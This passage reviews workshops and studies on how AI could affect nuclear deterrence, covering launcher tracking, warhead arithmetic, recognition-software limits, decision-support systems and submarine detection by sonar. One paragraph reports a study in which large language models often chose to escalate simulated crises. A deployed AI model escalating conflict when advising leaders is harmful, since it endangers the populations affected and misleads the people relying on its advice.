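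"Subversionists" focus on how an adversary could hack the software, corrupt the data it learns from or manipulate what it sees. *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the example of a vehicle painted to mislead the software. A state can also set false precedents, for instance by driving its launchers for years along roads it would never use in a war.

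Such tricks could help or harm stability. A government confident that it can fool an adversary's tracking software can feel safe again about its mobile launchers. But if it believes it can also fool the adversary's early-warning software, it may decide it could strike first and escape retaliation.

The camps partly answer different questions, so Complacents can be right that the tracker will fail while Alarmists are right that its failure will not prevent a crisis. The Subversionists' reassurance is also incomplete, because a state cannot test its decoys against an adversary's secret software. It would have to trust that the decoys worked, just as it would have to guess how well the tracker worked. Geist and Lohn do not say how many participants belonged to each camp.

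The participants were also divided over using AI to advise leaders in a crisis. Some wanted to keep crisis decisions strictly human, while others thought that was unrealistic. Geist and Lohn noticed that younger participants seemed more comfortable with AI advice, though the two call this evidence anecdotal.

### A tracking system that only seems to work

The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018), an account of the workshops, reports that many of the AI experts doubted the technology would be good enough by 2040 to matter much in nuclear decisions. The strategists replied that it would matter if an adversary merely believed it was good enough.

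If one state relies on hidden launchers and its rival buys sensors and software that might find them, the first state has to guess how well the software works, because it cannot inspect it. Underestimating the software could lead to the loss of the whole arsenal, a greater risk than spending too much on defenses. The state therefore has reason to assume the software works well, and may build more missiles, keep them on higher alert or prepare to fire as soon as its radars indicate an attack. In a crisis, Geist told the World Economic Forum, leaders who thought they would lose by hesitating might have "itchier trigger fingers."

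Missile defence provides the best historical evidence that states respond to capabilities that do not yet exist. Loss (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* that China and Russia worry about American missile defences mainly because of what later versions might do. Experts generally agree that the present systems could not stop the missiles that survived a surprise attack, yet Russia cites future American defences to justify its expensive hypersonic weapons.

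Geist and Lohn's own examples are less direct. One is Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry an enormous warhead to the American coast, which Russian television revealed in a supposedly accidental leak in November 2015. Another is the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile of a type that Russia had once planned to give up. They link both weapons to Russia's fears for its retaliatory forces, and think that worry about mobile launchers in particular contributed to the Sarmat. But those fears also concerned missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, so neither example isolates the effect of tracking software. American intelligence agencies were developing such software in the $10 million launcher-recognition project that Defense One reported in 2016, but Geist and Lohn do not connect any Russian or Chinese decision to it.

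The Cold War hunt for submarines supports part of the argument. When Soviet leaders learned that the US Navy was tracking their submarines, they responded with an engineering programme rather than a nuclear attack. This is fairly good evidence that fear of being found can contribute to an arms race. No comparable case shows that this fear would make a government fire first, and the argument for that danger depends mostly on reasoning about how leaders would behave under pressure.

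Geist and Lohn suggest that a tracker that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works fully. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and its rival can find about 80 of them. The state has a reason to resist the rival's demands, because 20 launchers would survive an attack, but it also has a reason to fire early, before it loses the rest. The rival may hope that its software will perform better than expected. If the rival could certainly find all 100 and both governments knew it, the weaker one might give in. Geist and Lohn note that a state can win concessions this way without fighting.

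This is plausible but not certain. A perfect tracker would let a state disarm its rival whenever it liked, without fear of retaliation, so the rival would also have a strong reason to fire before it was disarmed. A nearly working tracker leaves more room for war through misjudgement. Which tracker is worse depends on whether the stronger state would use its power and whether the weaker one would back down, and the workshops could not settle either point.

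RAND's participants agreed that the riskiest period comes just after AI makes something new possible, before anyone understands its limits. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a later essay collection in the Texas National Security Review, likewise suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain experience with it. Both sides would have longer to learn what a tracker could do if engineers perfected it in peacetime than if it were rushed into service during a crisis.

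### How many warheads it takes to destroy one launcher

Geist and Lohn tested the technical side of the problem with a RAND model based on unpublished research by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers. The model accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing, but its most striking result holds even if the attacker knows exactly where a launcher is when the weapon is fired.

Because the launcher can drive away while the attacker's weapons are in flight, their explosions have to cover every place the launcher could have reached. If it can drive in any direction, those places form a circle whose area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting.

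| Weapon | Yield | Warheads needed per launcher |
|---|---|---|
| W88 warhead on a submarine-launched missile, ten-minute flight | 475 kilotons | 3 |
| W76 warhead on a submarine-launched missile, ten-minute flight | 100 kilotons | 5 |
| Accurate nuclear cruise missile launched from close by | 30 or 200 kilotons | 1 or 2 |

The number of warheads an attacker needs rises steeply with flight time. If an attacker needs three W88s after ten minutes, doubling the time to 20 minutes quadruples the area of the circle and raises the number to eight or nine, even with the explosions spaced as efficiently as possible. With a five-minute flight, a single W88 or W76 would be enough. Geist and Lohn find that at flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons could become practical, and a government could threaten to use those far more believably than nuclear ones.

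If all 198 of Russia's mobile intercontinental launchers were on the road, covering them at these rates would take 594 W88s or 990 W76s. The W76 figure is more than half of all the warheads the United States has deployed, and it doesn't include warheads for Russia's silos and submarines or any used on false alarms.

Any gap in tracking before the launch makes the circle larger. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a research proposal by a physicist, criticises earlier studies for playing down regular gaps of tens of minutes, in which a launcher could repeatedly move tens of kilometres unseen. A 20-minute gap followed by a ten-minute flight would make the circle's area nine times as large as the flight alone would.

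AI could help by tracking the launcher up to the moment of firing and afterwards. RAND's chart measures flight time from the last update the weapon receives, so a missile that accepted new coordinates in flight would have a smaller circle to cover. But the missile would also have to steer towards the new position, and Geist and Lohn think substantially reducing the number of warheads would require extremely sophisticated guidance in the last part of the flight.

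The figures of three and five warheads are illustrative. Geist and Lohn do not give the launcher speed they assumed, and doubling that speed would quadruple the area of the circle. A launcher confined to roads could reach only part of the circle, which would help the attacker. The general result is more robust than the figures, because any moving target becomes harder to hit as the delay grows.

### Limits on where weapons are based

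If good software still needs weapons nearby, governments could try to limit the weapons. The San Francisco participants seemed to agree that treaties like those for nuclear weapons would not work for military AI. They thought other parts of the system, such as the aircraft and satellites that carry its sensors, might be easier to monitor. Several AI researchers suggested controlling advanced chips, since few factories make them, but many other participants were sceptical.

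Geist and Lohn propose verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike beyond a certain distance from mobile launchers. They want to prevent a crisis in which an attacker with weapons in place might know the launchers' locations for only minutes and would feel pressure to strike in that time. The launchers' owner, seeing those weapons arrive near its borders, might feel pressure to fire first.

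They do not say what the distance should be. A cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour covers 75 kilometres in five minutes, so an attacker would have to bring such missiles deep into Russia or China to reach launchers far inland in that time. A ban on nearby bases would not prevent this, because stealthy bombers or drones could carry the missiles in. A missile at five times the speed of sound would cover about 500 kilometres in five minutes, so the limit would have to grow as weapons became faster.

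The proposed limit on nearby weapons would do the most good in North Korea, which is small enough for the limit to protect many of its launchers. But agreement would be hardest to reach there, because American and South Korean forces close to the border also defend South Korea against invasion, and neither government would readily move them back.

### The Livermore workshop

Livermore's Center for Global Security Research held its workshop on 20 and 21 September 2018 with Technology for Global Security, a group that connects technology and policy experts. Policymakers, scholars, technical experts and people from private companies discussed whether the US government should change its approach to nuclear deterrence and strategic stability because of AI. *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, the workshop account by Gasser, Loss and Reddie, does not attribute views to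 named participants or give the number who attended.

The five panels covered the meaning of strategic stability, the adoption of AI in the United States, Russia and China, AI's effects on deterrence, its use on the battlefield, and what the United States should do. The discussion began with the admission that "direct evidence is in short supply." Some participants said an AI arms race was already under way. Others thought people had exaggerated the consequences for international security, because AI systems depended on unreliable data, made odd mistakes and could not explain their conclusions. Participants returned throughout the two days to the gap between what militaries might do with AI and what the technology was ready for.

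Participants described how an advanced state might combine several technologies in a disarming strike. AI could improve intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance enough for the state to find an opponent's nuclear forces and destroy them with conventional weapons, and better missile defences could then stop whatever survived. An opponent who feared this would have good reason to fire on warning of an attack and to buy more mobile launchers. In the final panel, participants judged that the ability to carry out such a strike was not yet mature, but that even the perception that an adversary might consider one could be destabilising.

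Gasser and colleagues also report that participants thought leaders of any political system were very unlikely to knowingly give AI launch authority. The participants doubted that traditional arms control could contain the technology, because most AI also has civilian uses and inspectors would find it nearly impossible to verify limits. But they agreed that the subject belonged in future talks between the United States, Russia and China.

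The Livermore workshop reached much the same view about perception as RAND's, but not independently. Its reading list, *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (Loss 2018), included the RAND paper with a summary of its argument, along with Bracken's 2016 article on the hunt for mobile missiles and Lieber and Press's 2017 article. Some people may have attended both workshops, since RAND's nuclear experts included national laboratory staff. Outsiders cannot check this because RAND held its sessions under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it.

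The choice of participants limits what either series can show. RAND's three workshops had 50 places in all, and RAND's own researchers filled many of the places at the first workshop. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the AI engineers who took part were probably unusually interested in safety. Neither report describes a systematic way of choosing participants or gives the results of a vote, so phrases such as "participants seemed to agree" rest on the organisers' impressions. The reports also don't mention any Russian or Chinese participants, although the main argument is about what the Russian and Chinese governments would believe.

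The disagreement in San Francisco is more informative than most of the consensus. Some well-informed people with different training drew opposite conclusions about the same problem because they disagreed about whether defenders could fool the software. A workshop of 19 people cannot show how common each view is among AI researchers or nuclear specialists generally, or which view is right.

### Livermore's study of image recognition

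Rafael Loss, who had compiled the reading list for the Livermore workshop and helped write it up, took up the technical question in 2019. He drew on *MAD in an AI Future?*, a Livermore study by the computer scientist Joseph Johnson, and the two published a shorter version together. Loss objected that Lieber and Press, in their model of North Korea, had assumed that an attacker would recognise any launcher within view of its sensors.

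Recognition software learns from labelled pictures, and there are far more pictures of commercial trucks than of missile launchers. If a region has a million vehicles and 100 of them are launchers, a program that never reports a launcher classifies 99.99% of the vehicles correctly. Training that rewards overall accuracy can therefore make the software more likely to miss launchers. Engineers can add artificial pictures of launchers, but Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, warn that the software may then mistake ordinary trucks for launchers. A picture also may not show what a vehicle is for, especially if its owner has disguised it.

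Some of their more theoretical arguments are weaker. They cite a proof that no single algorithm is best at every possible task, but an attacker needs only one that is good at finding launchers. They also compare the difficulty of scaling up AI to that of finding the shortest route through a list of cities, which they say even an unimaginably large computer could not do for 120 cities. That is true only if the computer tries every route. In 1977 the mathematician Martin Grötschel used a cleverer method to find the shortest route through 120 West German cities. Recognition software has also improved greatly since 2019, and Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make disarming strikes possible.

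Their point about testing has held up better. A planner has to know how well the software works before ordering a strike, and Loss argues that only real use can fully show this. In 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, 15 American intelligence agencies and military commands jointly mapped likely hiding places and routes for Iraq's Scud missiles. No Scuds appeared, so the improved system was never tested in real use.

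To have a 90% chance of finding all of 100 launchers, the attacker would have to find each one with a probability of about 99.9%, if the misses were independent. Testers would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a miss to be 95% confident that the software was that reliable. Peacetime exercises could supply some of those trials, but crews might behave differently in a war. A disguise that worked against the software once could also hide many launchers at the same time.

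Loss and Johnson conclude that fears for nuclear deterrence are overstated, because AI cannot be relied on for near-perfect results against an opponent who is trying to hide. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, replied within weeks in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (2019). He accepts most of the technical limits but points out that AI would not work alone. Spies and other sensors would also supply information, and human analysts could check the software's results. For example, a sighting of a submarine leaving its base would greatly reduce the area of ocean to search.

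Kallenborn acknowledges, though, that human checking takes time. Under RAND's model, if analysts lost sight of a launcher during a ten-minute check before a ten-minute flight, the attacker would have to cover four times as much area as without the check. Checking therefore helps most when a sensor can keep tracking the launcher during the check.

Kallenborn also argues that an attacker can wait for a moment when it knows where all its targets are, so it does not need a system that works every day. How often such a moment comes depends heavily on the number of launchers. Suppose that at any given time the attacker has a 90% chance of knowing where each one is, independently of the others. With ten launchers, it would know the position of all of them about 35% of the time. With 100, it would know them all about once in every 38,000 checks. The argument is much stronger for a state with a handful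 of launchers than for Russia. Even against such a state, the attacker would have to know exactly how many launchers there were to be sure it had found them all.

The two sides agree more on what governments might do with an imperfect system. Loss accepts that leaders who thought a nuclear attack was coming might find such a system good enough, because destroying most of the enemy's missiles would still save many lives at home. North Korea could respond by giving officers advance permission to launch, keeping warheads with the missiles and planning to use them early, all of which would raise the risk of an accidental or mistaken launch. It could also build more missiles. Loss warns that if the United States then expanded its ability to hunt them, China might conclude that its relatively small force was also in danger.

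## The Stockholm institute's regional studies, 2019 to 2025

SIPRI widened the debate beyond the American workshops through a two-year project with experts from Europe, East Asia and South Asia. In 2020 it concluded that AI was most likely to unsettle deterrence where one side was already much weaker than the other. Its later papers give more space to software that speeds up decisions in a crisis, but they still treat the search for hidden weapons as a danger.

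### The project

SIPRI held regional workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing in September 2018 and Colombo in February 2019. Participants at a fourth workshop, in New York, compared the regions. AI experts met specialists in nuclear strategy, arms control and regional security. Authors and participants came from every nuclear-armed state except North Korea.

Three books of essays share the title *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Boulanin (2019) edited the first, which has 14 contributors from Europe, Russia and the United States. Saalman (2019) edited the second, which has 13 contributors from East Asia, Russia and the United States. Topychkanov (2020) edited the third, which has essays by eight experts on South Asia. The three editors and two colleagues then wrote the project's final report, which SIPRI published in June 2020.

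Signed essays are easier to weigh than the anonymous remarks from RAND's sessions because readers can see who holds which view. The final report is vaguer about the workshops, attributing many statements to "experts" or "some participants" and giving no vote counts.

### What states had disclosed by 2020

SIPRI looked at four ways nuclear-armed states might use AI. It saw major promise in early warning and in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. A drone could process images on board and detect unusual movements of troops or weapons, and software could search intelligence files for signs that an enemy was preparing to attack. Uncrewed vehicles can also keep watch for longer than crewed ones. A solar-powered Airbus drone stayed in the air for 26 days in 2018, and some underwater vehicles can operate for months.

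SIPRI expected much less change in nuclear command and control. Militaries had automated much of it decades earlier, engineers cannot fully explain how learning software reaches its results, and older, rule-based programs can handle most of the tasks. The Soviet Union's Perimetr system, deployed in 1985, for example, needed no machine learning. Once someone switched it on, it checked whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and whether the link to the General Staff was dead. If both were true, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

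Software could help nuclear-armed missiles and drones navigate when an enemy jams their radio links. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone once known as Status-6, has a reported range of 10,000 kilometres and can dive to 1,000 metres. Operators cannot steer it remotely at that distance and depth, so it has to navigate on its own.

The last area was non-nuclear forces, including conventional missiles, missile defences, hacking and jamming. Russia had already added robots to the units that guard its mobile Yars missiles.

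Air-defence systems have used automatic target recognition since the 1970s, but their designers had to supply examples of each target against every background and in all weather. SIPRI thought machine learning could make this much easier by training on realistic artificial data. Loss and Johnson were warier of artificial images, but they were writing about missile launchers, and a bomber in the sky resembles far fewer other objects than a launcher on a road does.

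Most of this was a forecast of what states could do. Public evidence of what they were doing was limited, and very little of it concerned nuclear weapons specifically.

| State | Public evidence on military AI that SIPRI found by 2020 |
|---|---|
| United States | Strategies, road maps and reports that name the capabilities it wants |
| China and Russia | Official documents and programmes, with much the same priorities as the United States |
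| France and United Kingdom | High ambitions, but only early plans for their armed forces |
| India | Mainly civilian priorities, with new task forces on civilian and military uses |
| Pakistan | General aims for national competitiveness; only experts discussed military uses |
| North Korea | University research papers and signs of interest in cyberwarfare |

SIPRI left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. For North Korea, it relied partly on university papers about detecting network intrusions and helping robots avoid obstacles. It counted these as possible military work because the state controls all advanced research. The papers are weak evidence of military work, since civilian robots also need to avoid obstacles.

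The public record was still uneven six years later, when Saalman surveyed AI in Chinese, Indian and American nuclear forces for SIPRI (2026). According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's February 2026 newsletter, Saalman found that China and India had released little official information about their nuclear command systems, while the United States had published a great deal. Such a survey can therefore easily make the United States look further ahead than it is.

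### Who feared losing a second strike

In Boulanin's volume, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy questioned what he called the "sacrosanct assumption" that missile submarines are safe from a first strike. The fear is that autonomous vessels could become cheap enough for a navy to search much of an ocean with huge numbers of them.

SIPRI's final report rejects this for the open ocean, where sensors still work poorly and a small vehicle is useful only if it is in the right place. The report takes the idea more seriously for narrow waters, because China, France, India and Britain have few missile submarines, which may have to pass through places that autonomous vessels could easily watch.

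Suppose sensors in a strait detect half of the submarines that pass, and the hunter manages to follow every one it detects. If the defender has one submarine at sea, the hunter has a 50% chance of finding the whole force. With four at sea, the chance drops to about 6%. The assumption that the hunter can follow every submarine it detects works in its favor, because navies train their crews to shake off pursuers.

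Chinese experts showed a marked interest in this danger. SIPRI cites Li, a Chinese contributor to Saalman's volume, alongside Rickli. Li, another Chinese contributor named Cai, and Frank Sauer of Bundeswehr University Munich also discussed conventional weapons that AI might improve enough to destroy nuclear forces. Chen and Zhu of Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers.

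One expert on the East Asian panel said American advances had not yet had much effect on China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But the expert said other countries would have to respond if those advances threatened so many weapons that a second strike became a "third strike".

Russian concerns centred more on American missile defences and fast conventional missiles. SIPRI, citing the Russian contributor Vadim Kozyulin and others, links these concerns to the underwater drones and hypersonic gliders that Russia and China are developing. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, likewise suggested that Russia's sense of weakness could help explain its interest in the Poseidon underwater drone.

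Euro-Atlantic experts generally agreed that Western governments would not put nuclear weapons on fully autonomous aircraft or submarines. Horowitz, Saalman and the Pakistani analyst Saima Sial considered why a less secure state might do so. A government that doubts its existing weapons would survive an attack may accept a greater risk of losing control of a new one.

The Indian debate that SIPRI later recorded was largely about who controls a launch. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites retired military analysts who want human oversight and more openness between rivals. But Sethi (2026), an Indian nuclear specialist, lists four dangers from military AI, the first being that second-strike forces might not survive.

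These are signs of what people in each country worried about, but they do not show that the worries were justified. Chinese and Russian experts also have a reason to stress the threat from American technology, because they want the United States to limit it. The Euro-Atlantic contributors broadly agreed that foreseeable AI would be much more ordinary than its popular image, and that the main risk was militaries ignoring its limits.

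Arsenal size explains much of the difference. If better tracking allowed an attacker to destroy 90% of a force instead of 60%, a state with 200 missiles would have 20 left instead of 80, and 20 is still enough for devastating retaliation. A state with ten would have one left instead of four, and missile defences might stop it.

SIPRI expected AI to harm stability most between unequal rivals. It might improve stability between roughly equal rivals by giving both governments better warning and more confidence that they could retaliate. A weaker state could also use AI to protect its own forces and reduce its disadvantage.

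### Combat drones

Justin Bronk, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, wrote the chapter on uncrewed combat aircraft in Boulanin's volume. The chapter covers their advantages over other weapons, the state of the technology and why they would need to be autonomous. SIPRI's final report draws on Bronk's work to argue that stealthy autonomous aircraft could attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

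An uncrewed aircraft can stay up longer than a crewed one, and a government can send it into heavily defended airspace without risking a pilot. The defender will try to jam its radio link, but an autonomous drone can attack a launcher it has just found even without the link, which a remotely piloted drone cannot do.

Such an aircraft would also shorten the last step of the strike. A missile it fired from 20 kilometres away, travelling at 900 kilometres an hour, would arrive in 80 seconds. In that time, a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could reach any point within an area of about 1.4 square kilometres. If the weapon took ten minutes to arrive, the area would be almost 80 square kilometres. A seeker in the missile's nose could search the smaller area far more easily.

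Getting that close is the difficult part, because the aircraft would have to evade air defences. If the defender detected the first ones early, the attack could provoke the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

Drones could also cause a war that nobody planned. Participants in SIPRI's workshops discussed how a government might mistake a reconnaissance drone for an armed one, or suspect that a conventionally armed drone is carrying a nuclear weapon. An autonomous drone looks the same as a remotely piloted one. Governments may also send drones on missions they would consider too dangerous for a pilot, which would create more opportunities for such mistakes.

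### Fear, haste and false alarms

Like RAND's strategists, SIPRI thought a state might build more nuclear weapons or put them on higher alert because of an AI capability that its rival did not yet have. SIPRI added that the state might also automate nuclear launch, join a race to develop military AI, or drop a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Participants thought fear of AI would make a state raise its alert level only if relations were already getting much worse.

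Russia provides some evidence that new technology can prompt a rival to build more nuclear weapons. In 2014 the United States announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology. Russian analysts openly discussed countering it with more nuclear weapons, much as the United States had relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s to make up for the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. This example is more relevant than RAND's, but it cannot show how much AI mattered because the American plan covered much more than AI.

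SIPRI also warned about states adopting AI before it is ready. A government that thinks it is falling behind may cut back on testing, and a fault in even a minor system in a nuclear force could be disastrous.

The workshops in Stockholm and New York discussed the false alarm of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Some participants feared that a modern officer would trust a machine-learning system more, because it would usually work better than the old one.

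A Russian expert replied that such false alarms "happen all the time", and that states with weapons on alert therefore check one warning system against another. SIPRI suggests that future systems would probably use different algorithms and different training data for the same reason.

Suppose each of two warning systems wrongly reports an attack once a year, for ten minutes at a time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong at once about every 26,000 years. If one in a hundred of these errors has a cause that affects both systems, such as a gap in shared training data, both will be wrong at once about every hundred years. The Russian expert's reassurance therefore depends on how different the systems are, which outsiders cannot check.

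Others at the workshops pointed out that poorer states might not be able to afford several good systems, and North Korea came up repeatedly. But North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly had no early-warning systems of this kind in 2020 and did not keep nuclear weapons ready to fire, so participants thought a similar incident there was unlikely outside a deep crisis or a war.

Too little trust in automated systems can be as dangerous as too much. SIPRI gives the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew acted on wrong assumptions that contradicted the data from their automated system. Good software cannot prevent this kind of mistake, because people under pressure may ignore it even when it is right.

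### Technical limits and decision-support software

Rapid progress in machine learning after 2020 led SIPRI to return to the subject. In 2024 it published *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence: Technological Promises and Practical Realities*, in which SIPRI researcher Vladislav Chernavskikh examined what advanced AI could do in nuclear forces, how far states were considering it and what would determine whether they adopted it.

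Chernavskikh and Palayer list three main limits of AI software in their June 2025 paper. It can learn a bias from its training data. It can be brittle, meaning that it fails when conditions differ from those it trained on. A program trained on pictures of launchers in summer, for example, might miss them under snow. The software can also be opaque, so that even its operators don't know why it reached a conclusion.

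Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train software on, which makes it tempting to rely on large language models. These models have learned from huge amounts of text but have no record of advising leaders in a real nuclear crisis. Both SIPRI papers cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which such models often chose to escalate simulated crises. Because a simulated crisis has no real consequences, the study is better evidence that these models need careful testing than of what a government using them would do.

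Chernavskikh and Palayer ask how AI in ordinary military work, rather than inside nuclear weapon systems, could lead to nuclear war. They begin with decision-support systems, software that can describe a situation to commanders, predict what will happen next or recommend an action.

Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that software is good at working out where a missile will land but much worse at working out what a government intends. If 20 launchers leave their garrison, a descriptive system marks them on a map, a predictive one might estimate a 70% chance that the enemy is preparing to attack, and a prescriptive one might advise striking first. The sighting may be correct, but the launchers could just as well have moved because the enemy was afraid of being attacked.

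The danger also depends on how each state organises its forces. Russia and the United States keep weapons ready to launch within minutes, so a leader could act on bad advice before anyone could correct it. China and India have usually stored their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which allows more time. Some presidents can order a launch alone, whereas China may require a collective decision. Requiring several people to approve each important step gives more chances to catch an error but takes longer, and a government that fears losing its missiles within minutes may not accept the delay.

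The other risk the studies discuss is autonomy in conventional weapons that can reach nuclear forces. By 2025 there were real examples to discuss, because Ukraine had used drones with AI to strike Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists attacks by uncrewed aircraft among the air attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

These strikes showed that a country without nuclear weapons can damage parts of a nuclear force. Air bases and large radars stay in place, so attacking them did not test whether AI can find hidden weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the attacks also do not prove that such strikes lead to nuclear war.

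### Seconds to decide

Su and colleagues describe a more alarming case from the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition. One of the targets was the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

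Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong reason to use more AI in its nuclear response. But faster software could not have determined the type of warhead from the missile's path, and even an instant analysis would have left a leader less than a minute to think. The adviser also had an interest in making India's attack sound reckless.

The search for hidden weapons can push states to make decisions faster. A state that fears an attacker could find its missiles may plan to launch on warning, firing them before the attack arrives. It then has only minutes to decide, which makes automated warning more attractive. It may also come to fear a missed attack more than a false alarm, and set its software to report weaker signals. This would make its missiles less likely to be destroyed on the ground, but would also make it more likely to start a war by mistake.

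Su and colleagues see signs that China and India are moving in this direction. China has expanded its missile silos and is building better warning radars and satellites. A retired Chinese missile officer has said China could retaliate before an enemy's warheads land. India now keeps some missiles in sealed canisters, which let crews store them with warheads attached, and it has reportedly discussed buying a long-range warning radar from Russia. Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet directly connected AI to these efforts, so the efforts are not evidence of AI's effects.

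Over this period, SIPRI added to its earlier concerns more than it replaced them. The 2020 report already warned that automation could shorten the time for decisions, but it discussed this mainly as a cause of accidents, and its list of destabilising technologies started with sensors that might find submarines. In June 2025, Chernavskikh and Palayer put decision-support software first. In October, Su and colleagues put nuclear command first, followed by threats to second-strike forces.

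Stronger states had also begun to fear that their nuclear forces could be found. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that the United States might need mobile intercontinental missiles, which it has never deployed, because AI and better sensors could threaten its submarines. In 2023 a committee of Britain's House of Lords acknowledged that AI might endanger second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first. Neither the report nor the committee measured how easy submarines have become to find.

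Analysts of South Asia still differ in emphasis. Sethi lists fears about second-strike forces first. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, is more concerned about AI in Indian and Pakistani conventional forces, where it could speed up weapons and leave leaders less time. Missiles take so little time to travel between the two countries that this second danger does not depend on a breakthrough in sensors.

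### What human control would cover

Fully automated nuclear launch was the only use of AI that made every SIPRI workshop participant uncomfortable in 2020. SIPRI thought states might agree to ban it, but verifying the ban would require inspectors to read the code of a nuclear command system, which no government was likely to allow.

Governments have since moved some way towards such a rule without inspections. France, Britain and the United States set out principles for responsible nuclear states in 2022. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan, France, Britain and the United States endorsed a similar point at an international summit on military AI that year.

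These promises leave the meaning of control open. A system with a human "in the loop" cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, wanted governments to go beyond such phrases and set clear limits on how much AI, and what kind, they would use in nuclear systems. In October Su and colleagues added that governments had still not defined which actions people must control. They proposed common testing and safety standards, and talks in which nuclear-armed states would identify the features of AI systems that they find most threatening.

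The talks could matter more for hidden weapons than the promises do. Even if a president keeps full control over every nuclear launch, a rival whose missiles are being tracked with AI has just as much reason to fear a disarming strike. SIPRI's 2020 report suggested a limit that would address this directly, in which states would agree to keep autonomous surveillance vehicles out of certain areas or restrict how long they operate there. Such a rule could protect the waters where submarines patrol, but navies would have to give up a tool they also use to find ordinary submarines, and a small underwater drone that broke the rule would be hard to detect.

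## Studies of whether missile submarines can still hide

In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) at the Australian National University (ANU) forecast how easy missile submarines would become to find. They put the chance that the oceans will become "transparent" by the 2050s at 80%, and doubted that submarines could do much about it.

Two later studies reach a different conclusion. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects American, Chinese and Russian missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that a threat to such submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Winter-Levy and Lalwani draw on this research in the dispute over much more advanced AI.

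### Why navies hunt by sound

Radar cannot reach a deep submarine because salt water conducts electricity. A radio wave entering the sea drives small electric currents that turn its energy into heat, and at radar frequencies the wave fades within centimetres. Blue-green laser light can reach a couple of hundred metres down in clear water before absorption and scattering leave too little light to return. Low-frequency sound loses so little energy to the water that it can travel hundreds of kilometres.

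Passive sonar detects sound without emitting any. It usually has a long line of underwater microphones, called hydrophones. Sound from one side reaches each hydrophone at a slightly different time, so a computer can shift the recordings in time until sound from one direction adds up and noise from other directions partly cancels. This gives a submarine's direction but not its distance, so the hunter has to change course and take more bearings to locate it.

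Active sonar measures distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. But a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sender can hear the echo, so it has a chance to avoid detection. Passive sonar is therefore the main threat to missile submarines, and they have become very hard to hear. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

### How far away a submarine can be heard

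Four quantities largely determine the range of a passive sonar. The source level is the loudness of the submarine, stated by convention for a distance of one metre. Transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on its way to the hydrophones. Background noise comes from ships, waves and animals. Processing gain is how much the hydrophones and their software raise the submarine's sound relative to that noise.

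Engineers express all four in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the power, 20 decibels means a hundred times, and 3 decibels means about double. The sonar detects the submarine when:

source level − transmission loss − background noise + processing gain ≥ detection threshold

The threshold is the margin by which a signal must stand out before the operator accepts it. A lower threshold catches fainter submarines but causes more false alarms.

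In an invented example, the source level is 120 decibels, the background noise is 65, the processing gain is 30 and the detection threshold is 5. The sound can lose 120 − 65 + 30 − 5 = 80 decibels and still be detectable. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the loss at a distance of r metres is 20 × log₁₀(r), which reaches 80 decibels at 10,000 metres, so the sonar can detect the submarine from up to 10 kilometres away.

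| Invented case | Loss the sound can suffer | Detection range |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine at 120 decibels | 80 decibels | 10 km |
| Same submarine, software adds 3 decibels of gain | 83 decibels | 14 km |
| Same submarine, background noise 10 decibels higher | 70 decibels | 3.2 km |
| Submarine at 110 decibels | 70 decibels | 3.2 km |
| Submarine at 90 decibels | 50 decibels | 0.3 km |

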